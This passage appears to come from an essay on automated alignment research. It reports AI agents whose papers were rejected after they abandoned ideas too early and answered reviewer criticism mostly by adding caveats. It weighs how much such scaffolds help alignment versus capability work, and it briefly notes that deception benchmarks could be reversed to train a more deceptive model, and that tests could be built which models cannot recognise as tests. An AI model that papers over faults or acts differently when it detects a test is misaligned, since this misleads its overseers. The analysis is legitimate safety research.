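The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, though most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the human reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas and dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Neither agent spent even half its credit. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, nearly all the same failures appeared.

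The sample is tiny, and the reviewers had already answered the questions their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, the results were far from acceptable. The two agents also had the same weaknesses on quite different subjects, which fits the July critic's view that alignment and capability research share their main obstacles.

Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of frontier AI development is answering open-ended questions and how much is raising a known score. If capability research involves more score-raising than alignment research does, current scaffolds will help it more. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Some serious alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which would make each test of a repair slow and expensive.

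### What an alignment team adds

Supporters of automated alignment research can reply that capability teams already had such loops. AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to search for better algorithms, dates from 2025, and autoresearch was public in March 2026, a month before Wen and colleagues described their agents. On this view, an alignment scaffold mostly helps alignment researchers catch up.

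An invented example shows when that reply works. Suppose a new scaffold makes a team 10 points better at research than it would be with no scaffold, whatever the subject. If neither the alignment team nor the capability team had a scaffold before, both gain 10 points and the spillover ratio *k* is 1. If only the capability team already had one, worth 9 points, it gains 1 point while the alignment team gains 10, and *k* falls to 0.1.

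But the alignment team could have copied the existing scaffold. Compared with that, the new one adds only 1 point for each team, so *k* is back to 1. The low figure includes gains the alignment team could have had by copying. The danger is also smaller, since the capability team gains 1 point instead of 10.

An alignment team's contributions beyond what anyone could copy from autoresearch are mostly in the scoring: benchmarks for deception or sycophancy, held-out versions of those benchmarks, and records of which repairs failed. These are of limited use for making a model better at mathematics. Someone malicious could reverse the score and search for training that makes a model more deceptive, but they would need little help from a research team to do that.

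Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck is already moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test that the target model would find hard to recognise as a test. Automated researchers could then work on failures that have no benchmark yet. Capability teams would gain much less from the tool because they already have plenty of benchmarks.
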